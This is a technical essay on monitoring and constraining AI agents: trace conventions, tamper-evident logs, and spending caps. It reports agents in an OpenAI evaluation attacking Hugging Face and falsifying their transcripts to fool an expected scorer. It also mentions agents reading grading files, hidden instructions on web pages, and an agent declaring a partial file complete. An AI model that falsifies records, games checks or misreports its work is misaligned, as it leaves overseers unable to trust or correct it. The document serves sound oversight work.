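OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how this looks for a coding agent. An "invoke_agent" span sits at the top of the tree, with a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call below it. By May 2026, Microsoft's VS Code Copilot could export traces, metrics and events in this format. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exported metrics and log events, and Claude Code also had a trial version of trace export. In October, Anthropic extended trace export to its developer platform as a public beta (Smith,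 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

The conventions are unfinished. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that they all still had the status "Development" on 4 December 2026, meaning that field names could change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. The project later moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to the software company TrueFoundry.

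Programs built for older versions should keep producing the old names unless the user switches them over. This protects existing dashboards, but two programs can then both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce records that don't match.

The defaults are a bigger problem for an operator who wants to catch unintended actions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation name in every tool span. It recommends including the tool's name, but the tool's arguments and result are "opt-in", so software leaves them out until the user asks for them. With those defaults, the operator of the supplier agent would see that "rent_machines" ran for five seconds without an error, and the record would look the same if the agent had rented one small machine.

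OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the token counts. As of April 2026, it listed none for the credential, the approval, the monetary cost or whether the action was reversible. An operator can add such fields, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

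The same field name can also mean different things. Holloran points out that providers count input tokens differently. OpenAI's count includes text stored from earlier calls, which is billed at a discount, whereas Anthropic's leaves it out and reports it separately. If a call sends 100,000 tokens, 95,000 of them stored, OpenAI's method gives 100,000 and Anthropic's gives 5,000. OpenTelemetry's convention is to record the full total, but software that copies the provider's number will make one of two identical calls look far cheaper than the other. Holloran recommends converting the counts before storing them and keeping prices in a separate table, so that old records don't have to be rewritten when prices change.

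Under the conventions, one span for a model call should cover all of its automatic retries, so that the recorded time matches the real wait. An operator looking for loops should also record the number of attempts, since a long span could contain one slow call or ten failed ones.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work while engineers review the plan and the code.

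### Storage and private data

The action log itself is small. If each record is two kilobytes, the supplier run's 4,000 tool calls take up eight megabytes, about the size of two or three photographs. A thousand such runs would take up eight gigabytes.

Transcripts can be far larger, mostly because the harness resends the history to the model at every step, so a log of full prompts stores the same text thousands of times. With an average prompt of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes, 4,000 steps would fill 1.6 gigabytes. If each step adds only four kilobytes of new text, storing just that text would take 16 megabytes. The operator should still keep every condensed version of the history, since otherwise nobody could tell what the model received. Screenshots from agents that operate a browser would add much more.

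Private data is harder to deal with. The supplier agent's transcript would contain names, email addresses and perhaps confidential discounts. Customer service and medical appointment agents handle much more sensitive material. Logs can also contain passwords. AgentTrace records the headers of web requests, which often contain login keys, and its paper describes no step for removing them. The CNCF team removes sensitive data before writing to the log, because people will search the log during an incident and a log full of credentials is itself a danger.

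Removing too much information from the log makes it useless. If the software blanks out every email address, the operator cannot tell whether the agent wrote to a supplier or to a competitor. The software can instead replace each address with a code that stays the same throughout the log, and store the list matching codes to addresses somewhere with stricter access controls. Secret keys don't need such a list, because the log can record the name of the credential instead of the key.

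OpenTelemetry recommends that operators with large volumes or sensitive data store message text and other bulky content separately and put only a reference in the trace. An engineer investigating a slow page could then see the timings without reading anyone's messages. This works only if the separate store keeps the content for as long as someone might need it.

### What may be sampled, and what must be kept

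Sampling means keeping only some of the data, often a random share. It works well for estimating averages but can easily miss rare events. A random tenth of the supplier agent's 4,000 calls would give a good estimate of how long pages take to load. But if the run contains 10 harmful calls and the operator keeps a random 1% of all calls, there is about a 90% chance that the log will contain none of them. With a 10% sample, the chance is still about 35%.

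Many systems decide whether to keep a span when it starts. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry lists only the operation's name as information the software should supply before that decision. The tool's name may also be available by then, but there is no way to know yet whether the call will succeed or what it will change.

Waiting until the end and keeping only the calls with errors or high costs would not solve the problem, because that filter could drop the rental of the five machines. The rental succeeded, and the run had spent only $6.40 by then. Wang and colleagues describe the same risk in research on long transcripts. Many methods shorten the record before analysing it, and if they cut the decisive passage, no later step can recover it.

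A defensible rule is to keep a short record of every tool call and to sample only bulky content. The short records take up eight megabytes per weekend, so there is little reason to drop any. The operator should also keep the full arguments and result of every call that could change something, spend money, send information out or start another agent. Calls that read private data should be kept in full too, because after a leak the operator has to work out what the agent had seen. The log should also include approvals, refusals and errors.

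The operator should assign tools to these categories before the run, according to what each tool could do, because judging calls by their outcome would miss harmful ones that succeed. A command line can do almost anything, so the harness should keep every command in full.

This leaves the text of public web pages, detailed timings and repeated checks on whether a job has finished. The operator may sample these, as long as the log keeps exact totals. Relux Works found that repeated checks can use a great many tokens, and their token use would be hard to measure from a sample without totals.

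A public page may contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to do something harmful an hour later, and the attacker may have changed the page by the time anyone looks. The harness should therefore keep all content until someone has checked the outcome of the run before deleting any of it. It should keep the short records and the full details of consequential calls much longer, since some failures go unnoticed for months and the law may set a minimum retention period.

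The log can also fail while the agent is working. The CNCF team advises that an agent should never wait for its tracing system, even if some data is lost. That is reasonable when the agent is reading a price page, but before a call that could do lasting harm, the harness should save the first half of the record and refuse the call if saving fails. If the logging system failed, the supplier agent could keep collecting prices but could not rent machines or send emails until the log was working again.

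## Can the record be trusted?

An action log helps an operator only if it matches what the agent did. Sometimes it doesn't, because the harness didn't detect part of the action, the harness failed to save something it detected, or the agent tampered with the record.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records what the harness sends and receives in each tool call. If the supplier agent runs a script to update its price table, the transcript contains the command and any text the script printed. It does not show which files the script opened, which websites it contacted or which other programs it started. A script that also uploaded the company's customer list could leave the same transcript as one that only updated prices.

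A harness can also fail to save events that it handled. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for sending several calls or an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. An investigator would want to know what the agent had tried to do, but nothing in those transcripts shows that anything is missing. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, *Hearsay* found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

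The agent's reasoning is often missing too. Some providers withhold the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the readable version is a summary, and the full version is encrypted and sent back to the model by the harness with the next request. OpenAI's reference page *Class ResponseReasoningItem* lists a similar encrypted field. An operator can store the encrypted text but can't read it, so the log holds at most a readable summary of why the agent acted.

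### Recording from the operating system

Monitoring tools can record what a script does from outside the agent. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents one that runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and of every program it starts. A system call is a request to the operating system, which a program must make to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. AgentSpy needs no changes to the agent and does not depend on what the agent reports.

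In the main example, an agent checks a bibliography for invented references. It ran a short piece of code that the transcript recorded as a single action, while the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. In a sabotaged version of the task, a script uploads the user's private login keys and then does the expected check. The transcript shows one command that finished successfully, while the system calls show the script opening a key and contacting an outside server.

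To test the tool, they ran 77 tasks three times each with Codex and three different models. All three runs passed their tests in 88 combinations of task and model. In 16 of these (18%), the recordings showed activity unrelated to the task, most often contact with an irrelevant online service. In six, the agent read the files used to grade its work. In 15 (17%), it reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task.

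These findings show what outcome tests miss. They are weaker evidence about what transcripts miss, because an unnecessary web search can appear in a transcript. Bühler and colleagues did not count how many of the problems a careful reader would have found in the transcripts.

A separate experiment tested harmful scripts, the case in which a transcript reveals least. The researchers used five kinds of attack and ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. Fixed rules about system calls flagged 14 of those 18 runs and raised no alert in the other 32. The four misses (22%) all involved the same script, which changed a setting inside the agent's permitted folder and would have done damage only later. The results are encouraging, but five scripts and 32 harmless runs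 are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent.

Recording did not noticeably slow the agent. The team compared 120 runs with recording and 120 without, and found no significant difference on any of the 12 tasks. But each task had only ten runs of each kind, and the agent's speed varied so much that only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

Bühler and colleagues designed AgentSpy for trial runs, where a harmful script can finish without damaging anything real. An operator could also record system calls during real work, but those calls cover only the machine the agent runs on. If the supplier agent rented five large machines, the system calls would show that it connected to the cloud provider but not what it ordered.

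### When agents falsify their transcripts

The gaps described so far can arise without any attempt to deceive. But in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of them deliberately falsified their own transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

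Investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), meaning those transcripts did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small tests and obvious on inspection. Many agents also aimed to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases the investigators saw, when the agents reasoned about falsifying transcripts, they had the scorer in mind rather than people. That is only slightly reassuring for an operator, because an automated monitor that reads transcripts does much the same job as the scorer the agents imagined.

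OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used an unauthorised message board, where agents were sharing falsification methods, so the 7% is not a failure rate for agents in general. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most were not in the sample.

The figure may also be too low for the sample itself. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model search them for signs of tampering and then followed up on the results. This search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, and an earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified calls. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and more skilful falsification might have left no detectable signs.

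Wijk and colleagues disclose how much they relied on the model. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. These problems make the percentage uncertain but cast little doubt on the basic finding, because some transcripts contained output that the recorded command could not have produced.

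### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The first remedy is to have a separate service write the log, using an account the agent has no credentials for. The Codex agent could not have deleted logs kept this way.

Dai and colleagues built such a service in two parts. One sits between the harness and the model, forwards every request and reply, and keeps a copy. The other records the programs that start and the files that change. In 84 of their runs, the harness could reach the network only through the recording service and could not write to the service's database.

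The record of programs matters when a false result reaches the model as well as the transcript, because the copy of the model's traffic then contains the same false result. The researchers tested this by changing the results of failed software tests to passes before either the model or the transcript received them. The record of programs included each test's actual exit code, and it exposed all 11 falsified results without flagging any of 14 honest runs.

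Few operators get this kind of record by default. The researchers had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and quote the lines that supported each verdict. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The next step is to keep the log in append-only storage. The storage service itself has to block changes and deletions, because instructing the agent not to make them would not prevent them. It must also be impossible to turn this protection off with the agent's credentials.

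This protects the log from the agent but not necessarily from the operator. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that an organisation runs for itself still requires others to trust that organisation. The manufacturer can accept that when it checks its own agent, but a supplier who disputes what the agent agreed to by email may not.

### How a hash chain works

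A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

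A toy version computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the number in the entry, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 00.

| Entry | Action | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rented 5 machines | 00 | 3 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 05 |
| 2 | Sent 20 emails | 05 | 3 × 5 + 20 = 35 | 35 |
| 3 | Loaded 40 pages | 35 | 3 × 35 + 40 = 145 | 45 |

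If someone changes the first entry to "Rented 1 machine", its fingerprint becomes 01, but the second entry still contains 05, so a check of the chain fails at the second entry.

A more careful forger would recalculate the fingerprints that follow. The second fingerprint would become 23 and the third 09, and the chain would be consistent again. The only remaining evidence is that the last fingerprint used to be 45. The operator therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where nobody who controls the log can change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests external append-only storage for this.

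Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the third entry is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain. In *BioFirewall* (2026), the checker therefore uses the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, both stored separately from the log.

Suppose the agent sends a 21st email by a route the logging service doesn't cover. The log gets no new entry, the fingerprints are still 05, 35 and 45, and every check succeeds. The fingerprints depend only on what the service wrote down, so the chain can't reveal the unlogged email or an entry that was false from the start.

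In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a hash chain with other integrity checks and detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry in simulated logs, with no false alarms. The complete system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the supplier agent's 4,000 tool calls, that is about 0.2 seconds and two megabytes, too little to justify leaving it out. But they state that their system does not guarantee a complete log.

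Dai and colleagues tested the weakness by making a harness leave a model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 records, but comparison with the separate recording service exposed every one.

### Comparing the log with independent records

To find actions missing from an agent's log, the operator needs a second record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example. A company's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, shows four such emails from the same account.

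The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account, so the email does not prove that the agent misbehaved. The operator could more easily rule out a human sender if the agent had its own account.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that better protection of the agent's log can't replace the gateway. Two versions of the same month, one with an unlogged email and one without, would produce the same log, so no check that uses only the agent's log can distinguish them.

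The comparison has to look for items missing from either the log or the outside record. An item that appears only in the outside record suggests that the log omitted something. If an item appears only in the log, the entry may be false, the action may have failed, or the outside record may be late.

Suppose the supplier agent's log shows one small machine, rented for 58 hours at $0.10 an hour, which should cost $5.80. The cloud bill is $237.80. The extra $232 is the price of one $4-an-hour machine for the same 58 hours, and the itemised bill gives its identifier. If that identifier isn't in the log, the agent or someone with its credentials rented the machine without a log entry.

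| Independent record | Unlogged action it can expose | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill or launch record | A rented machine | What the machine did |
| Card or bank statement | A purchase | Why the agent bought it |
| Mail gateway log | An email | Whether the agent or a person sent it |
| Network log | A connection to an unexpected server | What the agent sent, if the connection was encrypted |

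To find actions missing from the log while the agent is still running, a program would have to compare the log with launch records and network logs, because bills and statements arrive too late.

The accuracy of such comparisons depends on the rules for matching the records. With rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 clean ones. An earlier test found 109 of 115 altered records but at first also flagged 37 of 115 clean ones, mostly because of harmless differences in what each side had recorded. Adding exceptions to the rules reduced the false flags to one, though the researchers wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records. An operator should expect to adjust the rules on harmless runs first. The test runs lasted at most seven minutes, and a harness that condenses its history over several days would probably need more exceptions.

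Reading a transcript closely is a poor way to detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues gave groups of three people records with one careful alteration, a majority of the group noticed the change in 37% of cases and wrongly suspected 10% of the original records. One AI model caught 85% of the altered records but also wrongly suspected 42% of the originals.

In a real investigation, Wijk and colleagues checked agents' transcripts against an independent record, the agents' message board. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They found the exact tool call for 93 messages and the likely agent, but not the action, for another six. From this and other checks, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. But agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting the board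 before OpenAI copied its contents, so the investigators could not rule out that messages had been deleted or edited, though they thought this unlikely.

Some actions leave no outside record. If the supplier agent overwrites a local file through an unlogged script, no bill, bank statement or mail log will show it. The operator would need a recording from the operating system, or a backup to compare with the current file.

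## What do budget caps stop, and what do they miss?

A complete and accurate log would show that the supplier agent had rented five machines, but it would not stop the agent from renting a sixth. A hard cap would, because it blocks further actions once the agent reaches a set limit. An alert threshold only sends someone a message, and the agent keeps running until that person steps in.

The name of a setting does not show whether it blocks spending or only sends an alert. A Codex user who had set a $600 spending limit was billed $812.47 for July. Morales reports in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer received an $18,000 bill despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests. No agent caused that bill, but a runaway agent on the same account would have been subject to the same settings. An operator can test a limit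 by setting it to $1, running a harmless task, and timing how long the provider takes to refuse a request.

### What an operator can cap

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides a budget into a separate limit for each resource and ends the run when the agent reaches any of them. Its example includes limits of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5 of external costs, as well as a time limit. An operator whose agent can start other agents or rent machines should limit those too.

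| Cap on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Many small charges that add up | Charges that the provider reports late |
| Tokens | Long runs that reread their history | Tools that cost money but use few tokens |
| Calls | Endless retries | One very expensive call |
| Time | A run that everyone has forgotten | Fast spending, such as $50,000 in under an hour |
| Child agents | One request growing into 826 tasks | A single child that spends heavily |
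| Rented machines | Duplicate set-ups, as in the DN42 case | Other paid cloud services |

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build a harness. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a built-in cost budget. A step limit is a poor substitute because it doesn't control the price of each step. In *Token Budgets*, the source of the catalogue of 63 overruns, Khan (2026) gave agents a budget of about half a cent and found that step limits let spending reach roughly 14 times that amount.

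### Where to put a cap

A cap in the harness can block an action before it runs. The harness has the full request, so it can estimate the cost of a rental or count the recipients of an email. But the cap cannot stop spending that bypasses the harness, such as charges made by a script with its own key to the cloud account.

The model provider can count every token its models process, whichever program sent the request, but it has no record of the machines an agent rents elsewhere. Khan points out that client software cannot bypass a provider's limit on the length of a single answer, but such a limit does not restrict how many answers an agent can request.

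A cloud provider can enforce a rule against large machines immediately, because it can check a machine's size before granting the request. A spending limit relies on billing data, which according to InfoQ can lag by up to a day on AWS, delaying even the automatic responses of AWS Budgets.

Khan nevertheless recommends budget actions for operators who use Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, because AWS itself cuts off access and the agent's software cannot prevent that. InfoQ's criticism still applies, since the block can arrive hours late. One practitioner InfoQ cites estimated that a thief could spend the whole $14,000 from its stolen-key case before such a block took effect. InfoQ advises giving each agent its own cloud account, so that a ban on large machines doesn't interfere with anyone else's work.

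A payment card gives the least information, usually just the merchant and the amount, which is enough to refuse an ordinary purchase before the sale. But cloud services often charge after use. In the DN42 case, the charge reached the card a day later, and declining it would not normally have cancelled the debt.

These limits work best together. The supplier agent could have a $200 cap in the harness, a ban on large machines in the cloud account, and a somewhat higher cap at the model provider in case the harness fails.

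### How much an agent can overspend

If the only protection is an alert, the possible loss depends on how fast the agent spends and how long it takes someone to stop it:

**Overspend ≤ spending rate × (reporting delay + reaction time) + later charges from existing commitments**

The reporting delay is the time before spending appears in the data that triggers the alert. The reaction time runs from then until the agent stops. The spending rate should be the highest the agent could reach, because an average would understate a sudden burst.

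The accounting agent spent about $3.33 a call and $833 a minute. At that pace, a $500 cap that the harness checks before each call would stop the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds. If an alert went off at the start instead and someone responded ten minutes later, the agent would have spent about $8,300.

When an agent spends money slowly, people have more time to stop it. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days. The team found out from a $47,000 bill. The accounting agent spent a similar amount almost 300 times faster.

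| Case | Average rate | Cost of a ten-minute delay | Cost of a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $833 a minute | $8,333 | $1.2 million |
| DN42 | $4.54 a minute | $45 | $6,531 |
| Clarification loop | $2.97 a minute | $30 | $4,273 |

The accounting agent's loop would have reached $1.2 million only if it had continued at the same pace for a day, which some other limit might have prevented. In the other two cases, checking an up-to-date bill every day would have kept the loss to a few thousand dollars, and a person responding within ten minutes would have kept it trivial.

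The last term of the formula covers costs that continue after the agent stops. Suppose the supplier agent rents its five large machines, at $20 an hour in total, and reaches its $200 cap at about 8:40 a.m. on Saturday. If the cap only blocks new actions, the harness refuses any further ones but leaves the machines running, and they add another $966 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

### Reserving money before spending it

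A harness can avoid that outcome by counting the full cost of an action before allowing it. It approves an action only if:

**money spent + money reserved + worst-case cost of the action ≤ cap**

When the action finishes, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the rest. With $6.40 spent and nothing reserved, one small machine for 58 hours adds at most $5.80, for a total of $12.20, so the harness approves it. Five large machines for the same period would bring the total to $1,166.40, so the harness refuses them at 11 p.m. on Friday. This works only if the cloud provider enforces an end time on every rental, because otherwise the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

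Khan compared a tool that reserves money before each call with five existing tools, using a task that made the agent retry repeatedly on a two-cent budget. Three of the existing tools limited the number of steps, and two tracked money but checked it after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while the reserving tool never did. Khan had removed most of the randomness from the model, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and show how the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail. In 160 more varied runs, the reserving tool again stayed within budget every time.

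Khan developed the winning tool, but a four-line counter that used the same cost estimates did equally well for a single agent.

The worst-case cost of a call is hard to estimate. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, which can block work that the budget would cover. In a trial with a five-cent budget, the harness completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. Basing the estimate on earlier calls lowered the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly before each call nearly removed the excess but added one or two seconds per call, which is negligible for an agent working all weekend.

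Khan warns that when a model reasons before answering, the provider may bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length doesn't cover. The operator then needs the provider's own limit on reasoning, or the harness's worst-case estimate may be too low.

### Sharing a budget among parallel agents

Parallel agents can overspend even when each one checks the budget. Khan had three child agents share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each child estimated that its call would cost 31 units. All three read the balance before any had recorded a cost, so each found 60 units available and went ahead. The calls cost 23 units each, or 69 in total. The agents overspent in all 30 trials.

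One remedy is to make checking and reserving a single step that only one child can perform at a time. The first child then reserves 31 units, and the second is refused because two reservations would total 62. The shared budget held in all 30 trials, but only one child did any work in each. If another child had retried after the first finished, its call would have fit within the budget, since 23 plus 31 is 54.

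The other remedy is to divide the money in advance, which is safe but can leave every child agent with too little to be useful. Ye and Tan require the children's budgets to add up to no more than their parent's, and the same rule applies when a child starts children of its own. With 60 units, each of Khan's three child agents received 20, less than the estimated cost of a single call, so none could start. With 100 units, each received 33, and all three finished.

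*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents under enforced limits. The software counts each action against the limits of the child agent that took it and of every agent above it, so a parent's limit covers its own actions and those of all its descendants.

Child agents that share a balance must stay in contact with whatever keeps the count. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that if the agents must be able to spend even when they lose contact, the only safe arrangement is to divide the budget beforehand. Otherwise, two agents could unknowingly spend the same last dollar.

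Lost replies cause a subtler problem. Zhu and Wang imagine a budget of two payments, one for each of two children. The second child makes its payment. The first sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the parent. The second child receives that money and uses it for another payment. Then the first child's payment goes through after all, making three payments on a budget of two.

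Each step looked reasonable, but the software treated the lack of a reply as a failure. Zhu and Wang's method keeps the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened, and counts it as spent if none arrives. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the full reserved amount when the outcome is unclear. Some money may go unused, but that is better than paying twice. Zhu and Wang checked their method with mathematical models and simulated crashes, but did not test it in a live business.

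### Spending limits in agent payments

To tell an unfamiliar seller an agent's spending limit, the operator can issue a digitally signed credential that authorizes the agent to spend up to a set amount, such as $50. The seller checks the signature to confirm that the agent has not altered the amount, and refuses any larger order.

Zhu and Wang discuss AIP, a protocol for agent identity and permissions that puts a dollar ceiling in an agent's credential. A child agent's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's. However, the ceiling applies to each credential separately and is not a running balance, so the software that runs the agent still has to add up total spending.

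Suppose the supplier agent uses a $50 credential to order a $45 sample from each of ten suppliers. Each supplier finds a valid signature and an order below the limit, and the manufacturer owes $450. Issuing a separate credential for each child agent would not help, because the signatures prove what the operator authorised but don't record what other sellers have already charged.

A wallet with a shared balance does track total spending across orders. Khan describes ATXP, a payment service that rejects an agent's requests once its wallet is empty. If the supplier agent had to pay for its samples from a $200 wallet, it could buy four, for $180, and the fifth order would fail. An operator could use the credential to limit each order and the wallet to limit the total. There is little evidence on how well either limit works in practice, and Khan's comparison of tools did not include ATXP.

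### Noticing loops before the money runs out

A loop detector can stop some runs long before they reach a cap. If the accounting agent's retries were identical, a detector that stopped the run at the fifth retry would have limited the cost to about $17.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call repeated with the same arguments and result, so the repetition adds no information. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server but did not mark the one it found as visited, so its next two searches returned the same server. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found the same call on at least three consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's test runs.

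This definition fits repeated failed searches better than repeated actions that cost money. When the DN42 agent applied the same set-up file again, it got new machines. If each response listed the new machines' identifiers, the results differed, and a detector that required identical results would have missed the loop. The detector in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares only the tool name and arguments, and sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row. It would catch repeated rentals unless the agent changed a detail such as the machine's name.

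Either detector can also raise false alarms. An agent that checks every minute whether a machine has started will make the same call and get the same answer until the machine is ready. The operator could allow more repetitions for such checks than for rentals or payments, but the checks still need a limit because waiting used so many tokens in the Codex archive.

Some harnesses check for repetition in meaning. Once an agent has submitted at least three answers in a row, the harness in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a second model to check whether they are equivalent, and ends the run if they are. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) stops a group of agents revising a text once two successive drafts have barely changed, in one case after four rounds instead of six. This saves money but doesn't confirm the answer, because a draft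 can stop changing while it is still wrong.

Once a detector finds a loop, the harness can warn the agent or stop it. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic analysis, a reminder ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they hit the cap on calls. The sample is tiny, but it supports using a reminder first and a hard cap second, at least when each repetition is cheap. If each call costs $3.33, stopping the agent immediately would be safer.

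Developers can also look for loops before running an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without a reliable limit. The scanner reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the true share may be higher because nobody checked the rest by hand for loops the scanner missed. The count also leaves out loops that arise from a model's choices in code with a very high limit.

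### What caps do to the work itself

A cap can also stop an agent that would have succeeded. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured this effect with a small open model that repaired short programs. In the main test, the model worked on each of 136 tasks four times under every condition. It solved 73.5% without a tight cap and 53.5% with a cap that allowed about two attempts, but the tighter cap reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

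Most of that saving came from failed runs. Of the 544 runs without a tight cap, 144 failed, and 136 reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Those 136 runs, a quarter of the total, must have used the great majority of the tokens. The successful runs used few tokens by comparison, so a looser cap could probably have kept more of the successes and still avoided most of the waste. In support of this, the model solved 63.0% of a smaller set of tasks with a cap of one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. An operator can therefore check how many tokens successful runs of a task usually use and set the cap several times higher.

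Nabi and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent about its cap. Agents that knew the cap solved 57.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that received no message and 60.7% for agents that received an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Any extra sentence seems to have helped, and the information about the budget added nothing. A running countdown of the remaining tokens made no difference either. The test used a small model on short repairs, and a stronger agent with days to plan might make better use of the information.

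Some evidence suggests that stronger models also manage budgets badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate their remaining budget at each step and to warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that were likely to fail. Task performance correlated only weakly with the accuracy of budget estimates. Operators should not rely on an agent to abandon a failing task in time.

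Agents sometimes fall short for reasons other than a budget cap. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn a model's abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run. It then took 21 runs that had hit the limit and repeated them without it. Some agents did much better, but most of the shortfall had other causes. One agent handed in a partial file and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

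Caps make costs more predictable. In Ye and Tan's test of agents that revise their work over several rounds, caps cut token use by 90% and made it vary far less between runs. But caps can also make success less predictable. Nabi and colleagues found that capped agents were more likely to solve a task in one run and fail it in another, partly because they succeeded less often overall.

The experimental evidence is limited. The tests show that checking the budget before a call prevents overspending that checking afterwards allows. But Khan's budgets ranged from a fraction of a cent to 20 cents, and Nabi and colleagues used tasks of at most ten turns. None of the experiments shows how often a cap would prevent a large loss in a real business, or how much useful work it would interrupt over several days.

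### What an abrupt stop leaves half done

A cap may stop the agent in the middle of a task. If the supplier agent stops after emailing 250 of 500 suppliers, a second run may email the first 250 again. If it stops while overwriting the price file, the file may contain both old and new prices, with nothing to show which is which.

Harnesses differ in how they handle work that is unfinished when an agent reaches its cap. The harness that Nabi and colleagues built discarded late repairs without testing them, so it may have thrown away correct answers that the operator had already paid for. They report that SWE-agent instead submits whatever edits exist when it exceeds its dollar budget. That saves the work, but someone has to check whether the edits are complete.

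A gentler method reserves part of the budget for shutdown. At $190, the harness could block new rentals and emails, let the current file operation finish, switch off the machines and save a list of the suppliers already contacted. The last $10 would pay for this. Ordinary code should carry out these steps, because an agent that has just spent its budget in a loop may not be able to. To protect the price file, the agent can write a new copy and replace the old one only when the copy is complete.

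### Why a cap misses cheap destruction

Deleting PocketOS's database took one request and cost almost nothing, so no spending cap would have prevented it. Nor would a cap prevent an agent from overwriting the only copy of a file or emailing a confidential discount to a competitor. The damage from these actions is unrelated to their price.

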